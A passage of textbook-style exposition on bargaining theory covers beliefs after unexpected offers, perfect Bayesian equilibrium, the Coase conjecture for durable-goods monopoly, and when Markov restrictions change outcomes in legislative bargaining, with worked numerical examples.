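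## What should players believe after an offer nobody expected?

In every game so far, the players know one another's preferences, but real bargainers often don't. A seller may not know how much a buyer would pay, and a union may not know what wage a firm could afford. Game theorists call this incomplete information. A player's type is whatever that player alone knows about their own preferences. The other players know only how likely each type is.

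Off-path histories are harder to handle when players have private information. When a buyer makes an offer that the equilibrium rules out, the seller has to decide what the offer reveals about the buyer, and the best reply depends on that judgment. Subgame perfection gives little help because a subgame cannot begin at a point where a player is unsure which situation they are in, so the only subgame is often the whole game.

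### Beliefs as part of an equilibrium

The usual solution is to make beliefs part of the equilibrium. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of each player's strategy and each player's beliefs after every history. Each strategy must be optimal after every history, given the player's beliefs and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, whenever it applies.

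Suppose a seller thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the buyer is impatient. If an impatient buyer would certainly offer 0.6, and a patient one would do so a third of the time, then an offer of 0.6 raises the probability of impatience to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. If both types would certainly offer 0.6, the probability stays at 0.1. But if neither type would ever offer 0.5, applying Bayes' rule to an offer of 0.5 means dividing zero by zero, so the seller may assign any probability to the buyer being impatient.

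*A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences* (Rubinstein, 1985) studies a game in which this freedom matters a great deal. Two players take turns proposing how to divide one unit, and player 1 does not know which of two types player 2 is. Suppose player 1 is a seller with a discount factor of 0.9, and player 2 is a buyer whose discount factor is 0.95 if patient and 0.5 if impatient. The seller believes the buyer is impatient with probability 0.1.

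If the seller knew the buyer's type, the game would have a single outcome. A proposer with discount factor δ<sub>1</sub>, facing a responder with δ<sub>2</sub>, keeps (1 − δ<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − δ<sub>1</sub>δ<sub>2</sub>). The seller would therefore get 0.345 from a patient buyer and 0.909 from an impatient one. When the buyer proposes, the seller would accept nine tenths of those amounts, or 0.310 and 0.818 respectively.

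Now suppose the buyer makes the first offer and the seller does not know the buyer's type. In one equilibrium, both types offer the seller 0.6 and the seller accepts. The seller takes any other opening offer as proof that the buyer is impatient, and never revises that belief.

A patient buyer might prefer to offer 0.4, but the seller would take this as a sign of impatience, refuse and demand 0.909. The buyer would then do best to refuse and concede 0.818 one period later, keeping 0.182, which is worth 0.164 at the start. Conceding 0.818 at once would leave the buyer 0.182, while offering 0.6 as planned leaves 0.4, so the patient buyer offers 0.6. An impatient buyer loses even more by waiting and also offers 0.6.

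The seller has good reason to accept. Since both types offer 0.6, a seller who refused would still believe that the buyer is impatient with probability 0.1. Under the plan, the seller would then demand 0.345, the terms that suit a patient buyer, and both types would accept. That is worth 0.310 today. An impatient buyer would accept a demand as high as 0.655, but a patient buyer would refuse it. Since the buyer is patient with probability 0.9, demanding that much is worth only 0.317 in the next period, less than the 0.345 the seller could get by making the lower demand.

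The same argument works for any opening offer from 0.310 to 0.818. The seller's interpretation of offers that nobody makes sustains each one. That interpretation can be perverse, since a seller who expects 0.6 also takes an offer of 0.7 as proof of impatience and rejects it.

This kind of threat can work even in a game with a last round, unlike Shaked's punishments. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, point out that "threatening with beliefs" typically produces many equilibria even when bargaining must end after a fixed number of rounds. But the seller must have some way to act on the belief. If the buyer makes every offer and the seller is unsure only how much the buyer values the good, the seller gains nothing from believing that the buyer is keen, because the seller never gets to name a price. In the only equilibrium, the buyer offers the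 seller's cost and the seller accepts.

Rubinstein responded to the multiplicity of equilibria by studying a narrower class, in which the outcome is typically unique and depends in a clear way on the seller's initial belief. Other theorists chose different restrictions and got different predictions, which Ausubel and colleagues attributed to the "necessarily ad-hoc nature" of the criteria.

### What a Markov restriction adds

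With incomplete information, a player's best plan depends on their beliefs about the others' types, so those beliefs belong in the state. A Markov strategy can respond to the past only through current beliefs and anything else that still affects payoffs, such as a pending offer. Maskin and Tirole call the resulting concept Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

The Markov restriction limits how players act on their beliefs, but not which belief they should hold after a move that had probability zero. In the equilibrium above, the responses of the seller and of each buyer type depend only on the date, the current offer and the current belief, so every strategy is Markov. The strategies that support 0.35 or 0.8 are Markov too. Past moves affect play by changing the seller's belief, which a Markov strategy can depend on.

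A failed proposal drops out of the state when preferences are known, but when they are private, a failed offer still matters as long as the seller thinks it revealed something. To get a definite prediction, a researcher has to restrict beliefs as well as strategies.

### Nobody can signal what they do not know

Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, proposed the best-known restrictions. They apply to games with finitely many moves and types, in which everyone sees all the moves and the players' types are statistically independent. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, sets out three conditions:

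- After each period, the belief about a player's type may depend on the earlier history and on that player's own latest move, but not on anyone else's latest move.
- Players use Bayes' rule from one period to the next wherever it applies, even after an earlier surprise.
- Beliefs about different players' types remain independent of each other.

The first condition means players cannot signal what they do not know. A strange demand from the seller should not change anyone's opinion of the buyer's patience, because the seller has no private knowledge of it.

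Watson gives an example in which breaking this principle changes the outcome, although the example falls outside the class of games Fudenberg and Tirole covered. A fact is true or false with equal probability, and neither player knows which. Player 1 chooses a test. Player 2 sees the test and its result, then decides whether to act. Acting gives player 2 a payoff of 1 if the fact is true and −2 if it is false, while not acting gives 0. Player 1 wants player 2 to act in either case.

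Player 1's best test is always positive when the fact is true and positive half the time when it is false. After a positive result, the fact is true with probability 2/3, so acting is worth 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 and player 2 is just willing to act. A positive result occurs with probability 0.75, whereas a perfectly accurate test would persuade player 2 only half the time.

If beliefs after surprises are unrestricted, player 1 can choose the accurate test in equilibrium because player 2 would respond to the other test by concluding that the fact is false, whatever the result. But player 1 had no idea whether the fact was true, so the choice of test can't be evidence about it. Watson's plain consistency condition extends this principle to games like this one, leaving only equilibria in which player 1 chooses the test that is best for player 1.

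The principle does not narrow the range from 0.310 to 0.818 in the bargaining example. Buyers know how patient they are, so an unexpected offer could reveal it, and Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions let the seller conclude that the buyer is impatient. Eliminating the equilibria that depend on this conclusion requires an assumption about which type of buyer is more likely to make an unexpected offer.

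In 1998, Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere assumed that buyers in a strong position are far more likely than others to make an unplanned move. The seller must then take an unexpected offer as a sign of strength, unless a weak buyer could do as well by making it as in equilibrium. When the buyer has two possible valuations and the two sides alternate offers, this assumption gives a unique outcome for almost every initial belief. The buyer makes offers that are certain to fail until the seller is convinced that the valuation is low, and then makes a serious one. The assumption rules out the perverse readings, but it is still a convention about how to interpret mistakes, and nothing in the game's rules or the players' preferences supports it over the opposite convention.

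### The seller who cannot promise

The problem of interpreting unexpected offers largely disappears if the uninformed seller makes all the offers, because the informed buyer can then only accept or refuse. The economist Ronald Coase used this setting in a famous 1972 argument about a monopolist selling something that lasts forever, such as land.

Suppose the good costs the seller nothing and the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller names a price in each period until the buyer accepts. The single buyer can also be treated as a crowd of buyers who each want one unit and whose valuations are spread evenly over that range.

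If the seller could promise never to change the price, the best price would be 1/2. Half the buyers would pay it, for a profit of 1/4. But once those buyers have bought, everyone left values the good at less than 1/2, so the seller can earn more only by cutting the price. Buyers who foresee the cut will hesitate to pay 1/2. Coase conjectured that if the seller could change prices often enough, the price would fall to cost almost at once.

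A buyer with a higher valuation loses more by waiting, so buyers with higher valuations always buy first. After any series of refusals, the buyers left in the market are therefore those with valuations from 0 up to some number *h*. In a stationary equilibrium, a buyer with valuation *v* accepts any price up to a fixed maximum, whatever prices the seller has charged before.

Ausubel and colleagues note that stationarity is stronger than a Markov restriction, which would require the buyer to accept the same maximum price only after histories that leave the seller with the same belief. A Markov buyer could accept a price of 0.1 when *h* is 1 and refuse it when *h* is 0.7, but a stationary buyer would have to respond the same way in both cases.

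In the simplest stationary equilibrium, that maximum is *v*√(1 − δ), and the seller's price is proportional to *h*. At δ = 0.99, buyers accept up to a tenth of their valuation. Suppose the seller opens with a price *p*. Buyers with valuations above 10*p* accept, which brings in *p*(1 − 10*p*). The rest stay, and in this equilibrium a market with top valuation *h* is worth *h*²/22 to the seller. The total is therefore

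*p*(1 − 10*p*) + 0.99 × (10*p*)²/22 = *p* − 5.5*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 1/11, where it equals 1/22, which confirms the value assumed for *h* = 1. Buyers also behave optimally. A buyer with a valuation of 0.909 gains 0.818 by paying 0.091 now. If she waits one period for the next price of 0.083, she gains 0.826, which is worth the same 0.818 today.

The table shows what happens in this equilibrium as offers become more frequent, at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year.

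| Time between offers | Opening price | Seller's profit | Share of buyers still waiting after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.236 | 0.118 | 76% |
| One month | 0.083 | 0.042 | 35% |
| One week | 0.042 | 0.021 | 11% |
| One day | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.2% |

Being able to reprice more often harms the seller, because buyers know they can soon get a lower price by waiting. With daily offers, the seller earns about 3 per cent of the profit that a binding promise would bring. Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson proved more generally in 1986 that, in every stationary equilibrium, the opening price approaches cost as the time between offers shrinks to zero.

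Letting the buyer make offers as well changes little. A serious offer would show that the buyer's valuation was fairly high, and the seller could then get about half of that valuation. If the buyer stays quiet, the seller soon offers a price near zero. Under stationarity and some further assumptions, the buyer therefore never makes a serious offer once the intervals between offers are short enough. Ausubel and colleagues compare this to the right to remain silent. For uniformly distributed valuations, the result holds whenever δ is above 0.839.

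### A reputation for not cutting prices

Coase's conclusion depends on stationarity. Ausubel and Deneckere (1989) showed in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly* that without it, every profit between zero and the full monopoly level (1/4 in the example) is possible in equilibrium as offers become frequent.

To earn close to 1/4, the seller follows a price schedule that starts at 1/2 and then falls very slowly. Suppose the price falls by about 1 per cent a year and the seller names a price every month. A buyer gains little by waiting for such small reductions, so everyone with a valuation above 0.55 buys at once, which brings the seller 0.225. The other buyers buy gradually over many years and add about 0.023 in today's terms, for a total of 0.248.

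After the first month, the seller has already earned most of the profit but still has a reason to keep to this slow schedule. If the seller charges any other price, both sides switch to their behaviour in the stationary equilibrium. When the highest remaining valuation is 0.55, keeping to the schedule is worth 0.023, while abandoning it is worth only 0.042 × 0.55² = 0.013. With yearly offers, this threat would not deter the seller, because the stationary equilibrium would be worth 0.036.

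The stationary equilibrium that Coase predicted thus serves as the punishment that keeps the seller's price high. The more often the seller can change the price, the less that equilibrium is worth to the seller, and the more the seller loses by triggering it. The price still has to fall, however slowly, because if it stayed at 1/2 for ever, the seller would have no further sales to protect and would cut it straight away.

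The buyers already know everything about the seller, so a surprise offer changes their forecast of future prices, not their beliefs about the seller's type. Suppose only buyers with valuations up to 0.4 remain. The buyer with the highest valuation pays 0.36 if the seller has kept to the price schedule, but refuses anything above 0.04 if the seller has ever departed from it. The seller's belief about who remains is the same in both cases, so this behaviour violates a Markov restriction as well as stationarity.

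Ausubel and colleagues argue that it is wrong to assume such equilibria away. They compare doing so to restricting the repeated prisoner's dilemma to permanent defection, which would exclude many of the effects that led economists to study dynamic games. The comparison has some merit, since stationarity rules out by definition the familiar case of a firm that never holds sales because customers would then wait for the next one. But the construction shares a weakness with Shaked's, because a price of 0.49 instead of 0.50 destroys the seller's reputation as thoroughly as a price of 0.10. The construction also supports every lower profit, so the theory no longer predicts whether a monopolist has any power.

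### When the lowest valuation exceeds the cost

All this changes if even the least keen buyer values the good at clearly more than it costs the seller, which economists call the gap case. Suppose the cost is zero and the buyer's valuation is either 1 or 0.4, with equal probability. A seller who could make a binding promise about the price would charge 1 and expect to earn 0.5.

Without that power the seller can still sell at 0.4 at any time, because both types know that the price will never go lower and accept it. Once the seller is fairly sure that the valuation is 0.4, it is best to charge 0.4 and end the game, whatever the past prices were. A buyer with a valuation of 1 therefore knows that the price will fall to 0.4. At δ = 0.9, waiting one period for that price is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so this buyer pays at most 0.46 now. The seller opens with 0.46, which the buyer accepts if the valuation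 is 1, and otherwise charges 0.4 in the next period. The expected profit is 0.23 + 0.18 = 0.41, and as δ approaches 1 both the opening price and the profit approach 0.4.

The seller cannot sustain a reputation for high prices here. Once the keener type has bought, keeping prices high would mean giving up a certain 0.4 without influencing any buyer. This settles how the game ends, which determines what happens one step earlier, and so on back to the start. When valuations run all the way down to the cost, some buyers remain after any finite number of rounds, so there is no final round from which to reason backward.

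In the gap case, then, stationarity can be derived instead of assumed. Under a mild condition on how valuations are distributed near the bottom, every equilibrium outcome is also the outcome of a stationary equilibrium, and for almost every distribution there is only one. This holds however small the gap is. If valuations run from 0.01 to 1.01, the seller's opening price must approach 0.01 as offers become more frequent, but if they run from 0 to 1, so that there is no gap, the seller may earn anything up to 1/4. It is uncomfortable that the predictions differ so much, because few researchers could tell these two markets apart in data.

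The unique outcome also fits poorly with evidence from strikes. In the standard application, a union makes successively lower wage demands because it does not know what the firm can afford. The average strike in the United States lasts about 40 days, and Ausubel and colleagues observe that if unions can make a new demand every day, the model may predict strikes that are too short. Other factors could explain the difference, so long strikes are not direct evidence that bargainers use history-dependent strategies. For example, a strike may cost the firm little until its inventories run out, which gives it a reason to hold out at first.

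### Seventeen unexpected demands

A stationary buyer in Coase's market expects the same future prices whatever the seller has done. Ariel Rubinstein objected to this feature of stationary strategies in general and called it passivity of beliefs. In his example, which is close to the one from Binmore and colleagues, player 1 should demand half but has demanded 60 per cent for 17 periods in a row. Player 2 must still expect a demand for half in period 18.

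Rubinstein's version goes further by using the usual defence of stationarity as an argument against it. If theorists assume stationary strategies because people behave simply, player 2 should assume that player 1 behaves simply too. The simplest explanation for 17 demands for 60 per cent is that player 1 plans to demand 60 per cent every time. Rubinstein thinks that assuming stationarity removes much of what sequential games are meant to describe, namely how players' behaviour and beliefs change with experience.

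Maskin and Tirole say they are sympathetic but do not regard this as a criticism of Markov strategies. They think the story suggests a game in which players are unsure of each other's preferences. The right concept for that game is Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which player 2 does learn from player 1's actions.

The reply works if the model includes suitable types, because player 2's expectations can then respond to player 1's demands while every strategy remains Markov. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that player 1 is a stubborn type who always demands 60 per cent, while an ordinary player 1 makes that demand half the time. Each such demand doubles the odds that player 1 is stubborn, so the probability rises to 56 per cent after seven demands and above 99.9 per cent after 17.

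But the reply assumes a different game from the one in the models of Baron and Ferejohn, Kalandrakis and many others, where everyone's preferences are common knowledge and there is no type to learn about. In those models, player 2 has to treat all 17 demands as separate mistakes. If each mistake had a one in a hundred chance, the chance of 17 in a row would be one in 10<sup>34</sup>. The models contain no other explanation, though almost any would be more believable.

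Adding types may not be enough either. If every type is supposed to demand half, a demand for 60 per cent has probability zero. Bayes' rule does not determine what player 2 should believe after such a demand, so player 2 may keep the same beliefs as before. To rule that out, a theorist must give some type a reason to make the demand or impose a further condition on beliefs. The Markov restriction does not do either of these things.

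Coase's market shows a deeper limit, because it already has incomplete information. Suppose the seller names a price every week and has charged 0.5 for 17 weeks. In the stationary equilibrium no buyer would pay more than 0.044, so they have all refused, and the seller has learned nothing about them. The buyers' types are uncertain, but the seller's preferences are known, so the buyers have nothing to update and still expect a price of 0.042 in week 18. Yet they have reason to doubt the seller's plan, since two sellers with identical preferences can have different plans. Maskin and Tirole's reply lets players learn about preferences. Rubinstein's complaint also covers learning what somebody intends to do, which a stationary equilibrium doesn't allow unless each intention corresponds to a different type.

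## When does conditioning on the full history change nothing?

A strategy that responds to the past can influence behaviour only by changing what players expect to get next. The equilibria of Shaked and of Baron and Ferejohn can reward players for refusing because the rest of the game has many equilibria, which give the same player very different payoffs. If every subgame perfect equilibrium gave each player the same continuation value after every history, players would have nothing to use as a reward or a punishment, and the Markov restriction would not affect anyone's payoff.

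To test whether conditioning on the full history can change payoffs, we can look for the highest and lowest payoffs that a player in a given position, such as the one about to propose, could get in any subgame perfect equilibrium. The most one player can get depends on the least that the others will accept, so each bound limits the other. If the two bounds are equal, the payoff is unique, even without assuming Markov strategies.

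### Two bargainers

In Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide one unit until one accepts. Let *M* be the highest payoff that a proposer gets in any subgame perfect equilibrium, and *m* the lowest. Both players face the same game when they propose, so *M* and *m* apply to both.

A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one period later and gets at most *M*, which is worth δ*M* today. The responder will therefore accept any offer above δ*M*, whatever has happened before, and the proposer can count on 1 − δ*M*. By refusing, the responder can also get at least *m* next period, so the responder never settles for less than δ*m* and the proposer never gets more than 1 − δ*m*. (Waiting does not help the proposer, who would get at most δ(1 − *m*) that way.) This gives two inequalities:

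*m* ≥ 1 − δ*M* and *M* ≤ 1 − δ*m*.

Subtracting one inequality from the other gives *M* − *m* ≤ δ(*M* − *m*). Since δ is below 1, the gap *M* − *m* must be zero. Both inequalities then become equations, *M* = 1 − δ*m* and *m* = 1 − δ*M*, so *M* = *m* = 1/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 0.526 and the responder 0.474 in every subgame perfect equilibrium.

Shaked and Sutton's short proof of uniqueness, published in 1984, does not assume that players ignore the past. Binmore showed in 1987 that uniqueness also holds if a lottery picks the proposer in each period. If each player is equally likely to be picked, the proposer keeps 1 − δ/2, which is 0.55 when δ = 0.9.

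The step that guarantees the proposer a minimum fails when there is a third player. To be sure of agreement, the proposer would have to offer each responder the most that responder could expect after refusing. In Shaked's construction, either responder could get the whole unit in the next period, though not both, so the proposer would have to offer each of them δ. This guarantees the proposer only 1 − 2δ, which is negative at δ = 0.9. With only two players, there is no third player to receive the reward.

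### Policies on a line

Adding players does not always make history matter again. *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem* (Cho and Duggan, 2007) studies majority bargaining over a policy on a line, such as a tax rate. As in Baron and Ferejohn's game, a lottery picks a proposer, and the game ends when a proposal passes. Each member has a favourite policy, called an ideal point, and dislikes risk. The median member has equally many colleagues on each side.

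Cho and Duggan prove that as members become very patient, every policy that can pass in any subgame perfect equilibrium in pure strategies (where members do not randomise), after any history, approaches the median member's ideal point. Delay is possible, but everyone's payoff approaches what they would get if the median policy passed at once. In Baron and Ferejohn's folk theorem for dividing money, by contrast, patience makes every division possible.

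The proof bounds the policies that can pass. Suppose five members have ideal points 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, each has a one-in-five chance of proposing, and a member's loss from a policy is the square of its distance from their ideal point. Suppose the policies that can pass in some equilibrium run from 0.3 to 0.8. Members 1, 2 and 3 all prefer 0.3 to 0.8, so 0.8 is the worst outcome in the range for each of them. It can pass only if at least one of them is willing to accept it.

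Member 3 loses 0.09 if 0.8 passes. If member 3 refuses, the worst outcome is that 0.8 passes later, but there is a one-in-five chance that member 3 proposes next and can propose 0.5, which we assume for now would pass. The expected loss from refusing is therefore at most 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072, plus the loss from a short delay. Leaving out the delay, member 2 loses 0.303 if 0.8 passes and at most 0.255 in expectation by refusing, and for member 1 the losses are 0.64 and 0.562. If the members are patient enough to disregard the delay, all three refuse, so 0.8 could not pass after all.

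The same argument removes the worse end of any other range around the median. It requires more patience as the range narrows, because a member gains less by refusing. If the upper end is 0.56, for example, member 3 gains only 0.0007 by refusing, and a small loss from delay would outweigh that. The result therefore holds only in the limit of perfect patience, and Cho and Duggan note that less patient members may have several equilibria, even stationary ones.

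The argument depends on the assumption that the median policy would pass. Its opponents could defeat it only with the support of the median member or of somebody on each side of the median. But no prospect is better than 0.5 for members on both sides. If the policies that might follow a refusal average 0.6, member 2 would rather have 0.5, and the uncertainty makes the prospect worse. If they average 0.4, member 4 would rather have 0.5. The median policy is therefore certain to pass under a secret ballot, where nobody can reward or punish individual votes.

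Public votes make this harder to prove, because what follows a rejection can depend on who voted no. In an example from Cho and Duggan, the members vote on the median policy in the order 3, 1, 2, 4, 5. Member 3 votes yes and members 1 and 2 vote no. Member 4 prefers the median policy to what will follow if member 4 votes it down. But if member 4 votes yes, member 5 will cast the deciding no in return for a later outcome that member 4 likes even less, so member 4 votes no. The median policy can't be blocked this way if the order is 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, because the last two voters are then on opposite sides of the median, and no single later outcome can tempt them both to vote no. Cho and Duggan therefore assume that there is always some chance of an order that starts with the median member and then alternates between the sides.

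A member who refuses an extreme policy can therefore fall back on a proposal that nobody can organise a majority against. No such proposal exists when members divide a dollar, because Baron and Ferejohn's rewards can turn a majority against any division, even an equal split among five members.

Cho and Duggan's result allows the chance of proposing to depend on the history in almost any way, provided that it never falls too close to zero for anyone. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover strict turn-taking, or a game that David Primo studied in 2002, in which one person makes every proposal and the other can only accept or refuse. History-dependent strategies still cannot change the outcome of Primo's game, even when it is far from the voter's ideal point. Suppose the status quo is 0, the voter's ideal point is 0.4 and the proposer's is 1. The voter finds 0.8 as good as the status quo, so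 the proposer asks for 0.8 and gets it, however patient the voter is. To see why, let *G* be the most that the voter can gain over the status quo in any equilibrium. Refusing is worth at most δ*G* more than the status quo, so the proposer never has to concede more than that. *G* is then at most δ*G*, so it must be zero.

Cho and Duggan compare their theorem to one that Roger Lagunoff and Akihiko Matsui published in 1997, about two players who take turns moving and always receive identical payoffs. Suppose each player gets 2 in a period when both are at A, 1 when both are at B and 0 when they are apart, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9. If they chose simultaneously in every period, staying at B forever would be an equilibrium, because neither gains by moving alone. Now suppose only one can move in each period. Let *W* be the lowest equilibrium payoff for a mover whose partner is at A. Choosing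 A brings 2 now and leaves the partner in the same position, so *W* is at least 2 + 0.9*W*, and so at least 20. A mover whose partner is at B can therefore go to A, get nothing for one period and then get 20, which is worth 18 today, while staying at B forever is worth only 10. Patient players always end up at A, because neither can punish the other without suffering equally.

### Does a deadline help?

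Backward reasoning from the last round showed that three players who need unanimous consent have only one subgame perfect outcome when there is a deadline. But under majority rule, Norman (2002) found in *Legislative bargaining and coalition formation* that Baron and Ferejohn's game has a continuum of equilibrium divisions whenever it lasts at least three rounds. If the members are patient enough and the deadline is far enough away, any division that gives everybody something is an equilibrium outcome.

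History can matter when a proposer is indifferent between potential partners. Suppose three identical members bargain over up to three rounds with δ = 0.9. In the last round, the proposer takes everything, so each member expects one third before the proposer is drawn. A proposer in the second round must therefore offer a colleague 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 for their vote. The proposer keeps 0.7 whichever colleague gets the 0.3, so the choice of colleague can depend on what happened in the first round.

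Members can use this to reward each other. A member whom both colleagues would choose as a partner expects (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.433 from the second round, and one whom neither would choose expects 0.7/3 = 0.233. In first-round terms these are worth 0.39 and 0.21. Suppose member 1 proposes first and is supposed to offer (0.61, 0.21, 0.18). If this proposal fails, the others will avoid member 2 in the second round, so member 2 accepts 0.21. If member 1 asks for more than 0.61 and the proposal fails, the others will favour whichever colleague it offered more. That colleague was offered less than 0.39 and refuses, because waiting is worth 0.39. The other was offered less than 0.195 and also refuses, because waiting is worth at least 0.21. The proposal therefore fails.

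Similar plans support any share for the first proposer from 0.61 to 0.79, while the stationary share is 0.70. In the example, member 3 also receives a positive share although member 1 needs only one vote, which matches Norman's finding that proposers may give shares to more members than necessary.

Norman also found that these equilibria disappear for almost all combinations of discount factors when members differ in patience. If the three discount factors are 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, members 1, 2 and 3 need shares of at least 0.300, 0.297 and 0.293 to vote yes in the second round. Members 1 and 2 therefore both choose member 3 as their partner, and member 3 chooses member 2. Nobody is indifferent between partners any longer, and backward reasoning gives a single outcome.

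But this outcome is very different from the stationary equilibrium. Because both colleagues would choose member 3 in the second round, member 3 expects 0.43 from it and must be offered 0.378 in the first. Nobody would choose member 1 in the second round, so member 1 needs only 0.212 in the first. The most attractive partner in one round is therefore the least attractive in the round before, and with a long deadline the coalitions keep shifting. Norman concludes that the finite game, with or without the ties, does not help select an equilibrium in the infinite one. When members differ, a deadline makes the Markov restriction unnecessary but does not justify the stationary prediction.

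The shifting depends on rounds arriving at fixed times. In *A Continuous-Time Model of Multilateral Bargaining* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013), players receive chances to propose at random moments before a deadline, so continuation values change gradually. If one member starts to require a slightly larger share than the others to agree, proposers leave that member out until the difference disappears. Ambrus and Lu prove that every Markov perfect equilibrium of such a game gives the same expected payoffs.

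*Legislative Bargaining with Long Finite Horizons* (Ambrus and Lu, 2010) applies this model to majority rule and shows that payoffs approach those of the stationary equilibrium in the infinite game as the deadline moves further away. Suppose three very patient members receive 15, 25 and 60 per cent of the chances to propose. With a distant deadline, their expected payoffs are 0.286, 0.286 and 0.429. The first two expect the same payoff, even though the second proposes much more often, because colleagues choose the first more often as a partner. The third does better when the deadline is at an intermediate distance, because a proposer must offer weak members more for their votes when they have more time.

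This supports stationary payoffs as a prediction among Markov equilibria, but it does not show that history is irrelevant. Ambrus and Lu give a counterexample in which three equally active players can share 1 if all agree, while any two can share 0.75 without the third. When the deadline is distant, each player expects 0.25 in any Markov perfect equilibrium, because players keep forming pairs, which wastes a quarter of the total. If strategies can depend on history, each player can expect about one third before anyone has proposed. Until somebody refuses an offer, each proposer offers each of the others 0.25 and keeps 0.5. After a refusal, everyone returns to the Markov equilibrium. Responders accept because they would also expect 0.25 if they refused.

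Ambrus and Lu reply that such plans do not remain equilibria in nearby games with discrete rounds. For almost all proposal probabilities, those games have unique subgame perfect payoffs, which converge to the Markov payoffs as the rounds become shorter. The argument is reasonable if continuous time is only a convenient approximation. It does not work for games without a deadline, because the nearby games also have many equilibria.

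Two changes to the rules give stronger results. When every player must consent, Ambrus and Lu find a single subgame perfect equilibrium in their game with a deadline, although any division is possible without the deadline. In *Multilateral bargaining with concession costs*, Caruana, Einav and Quint let players revise their demands as often as they like before a deadline, at a cost that rises as the deadline approaches. That game also has a unique subgame perfect prediction, and the players agree immediately to avoid the cost.

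### When members know who will propose next

Norman's ties matter because the partner the proposer chooses receives something valuable. In *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2014), members still have to choose among identical partners, but the partners receive nothing.

One variant of Baron and Ferejohn's game differs only in that members learn something about the next proposer before they vote on the current proposal. For example, a published calendar might name the next proposer, or the rules might require parties to take turns. If a proposal needs *q* votes and members can always rule out at least *q* members as the next proposer, the first proposer takes everything. This happens in every subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with a deadline and in every Markov perfect equilibrium of the game without one.

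Suppose there are five members, a proposal needs three votes to pass, and everyone always knows who will propose next. The last proposer takes the whole unit. In the round before, every other member except the next proposer expects nothing if the proposal fails, so the current proposer can win their votes by offering them almost nothing. The same reasoning applies in every earlier round. Proposers can still choose partners based on past play, but the choice has no value to anyone.

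Even partial information about who will propose next shifts power to the proposer. The table applies Ali and colleagues' formulas to five members with δ = 0.9, assuming that everyone the members cannot rule out is equally likely to propose next.

| Members ruled out as next proposer | First proposer's expected share under Markov strategies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.640 |
| 1 | 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.829 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 |

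Without a deadline, the proof has to use bounds. The published version of Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019) gives a simple case. Let λ be the smallest share that a proposer keeps in any Markov perfect equilibrium. The first proposer can find two colleagues who will not propose next, and together these two expect at most 1 − λ in the next round. The proposer can therefore win their votes with at most δ(1 − λ) and keep at least 1 − δ(1 − λ). If δ were 0.9 and λ were 0.64, the proposer would keep at least 0.676, so 0.64 could not be the smallest share. The same contradiction rules out every λ below 1, so λ must be 1.

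The Markov assumption matters when the proposer works out how much to offer for two votes. Under Markov strategies, the two colleagues' prospects are the same whichever proposal fails, so the proposer can offer each just enough to win their vote. If strategies can depend on history, those prospects can change with the proposal, and the members can promise the money to whichever colleagues the proposal treats worst. Baron and Ferejohn's punishments therefore still work. In the five-member version set out earlier, whoever proposes next offers the division that everyone expects, so it doesn't matter whether members know in advance who that will be. At δ = 0.9, any division remains possible, including one that gives the first proposer nothing.

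With three members, the argument needs no Markov assumption. The proposer needs only one other vote, and at least one colleague will not be the next proposer. Let λ now be the smallest payoff that a proposer gets in any subgame perfect equilibrium. Whatever the history, that colleague can expect at most 1 − λ in the next round, so an offer just above δ(1 − λ) is sure to win their vote. The same calculation then gives λ = 1. The Markov prediction is therefore the same for legislatures of three and five, but only with three members must every subgame perfect equilibrium give that outcome.

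Ali and colleagues acknowledge that history-dependent strategies can support any division in such games. They adopt the Markov restriction partly because Markov strategies are simpler and partly because other researchers use it, which makes results easier to compare. They add that every Markov equilibrium in their game ends in immediate agreement, so the members have no common interest in coordinating on anything more complicated.

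That last argument is sound when members care only about their average share, since one member's gain is then always another's loss. It is weaker when they dislike risk, like the legislators in Bowen and Zahran's model. Before the lottery picks the first proposer, all five such members would prefer a history-dependent equilibrium that gives each of them a fifth of the unit over a one-in-five chance of getting all of it. Ali and colleagues extend their theorem to members who dislike risk and observe that extreme inequality persists even where equality would be more efficient.

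Their result about deadlines provides a better defence. With a deadline, however distant, the first proposer takes everything in every subgame perfect equilibrium, so the Markov prediction for the infinite game is also the limit of the predictions for finite games. In Norman's game, the Markov prediction does not match the finite-game predictions. The defence assumes that the chance to propose does not depend on members' past behaviour. If it did, past proposals and votes would be part of the state, and Ali and colleagues expect that even Markov strategies would support a very wide range of outcomes.

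Knowing the next proposer may matter much less when policies lie on a line. Ali and colleagues conjecture that patient members would still settle near the median, although Cho and Duggan's theorem does not cover a fixed order of proposers. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting in which one person makes all the proposals and each policy that passes becomes the new status quo. It shows that this agenda setter gets their favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial status quo, if preferences meet a condition that holds when members divide money and in many richer policy spaces.

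### What makes the restriction harmless

In each case where the bounds meet, some player has a move whose value doesn't depend on how the others interpret the past. In two-player bargaining, a player can offer the other slightly more than they could ever get by refusing. A committee member can propose the median policy, and a proposer in the last round can take everything. A seller whose buyer is certain to value the good above its cost can always sell at the lowest possible valuation. Such a guarantee limits what the other players can expect, which strengthens the guarantees available one step earlier.

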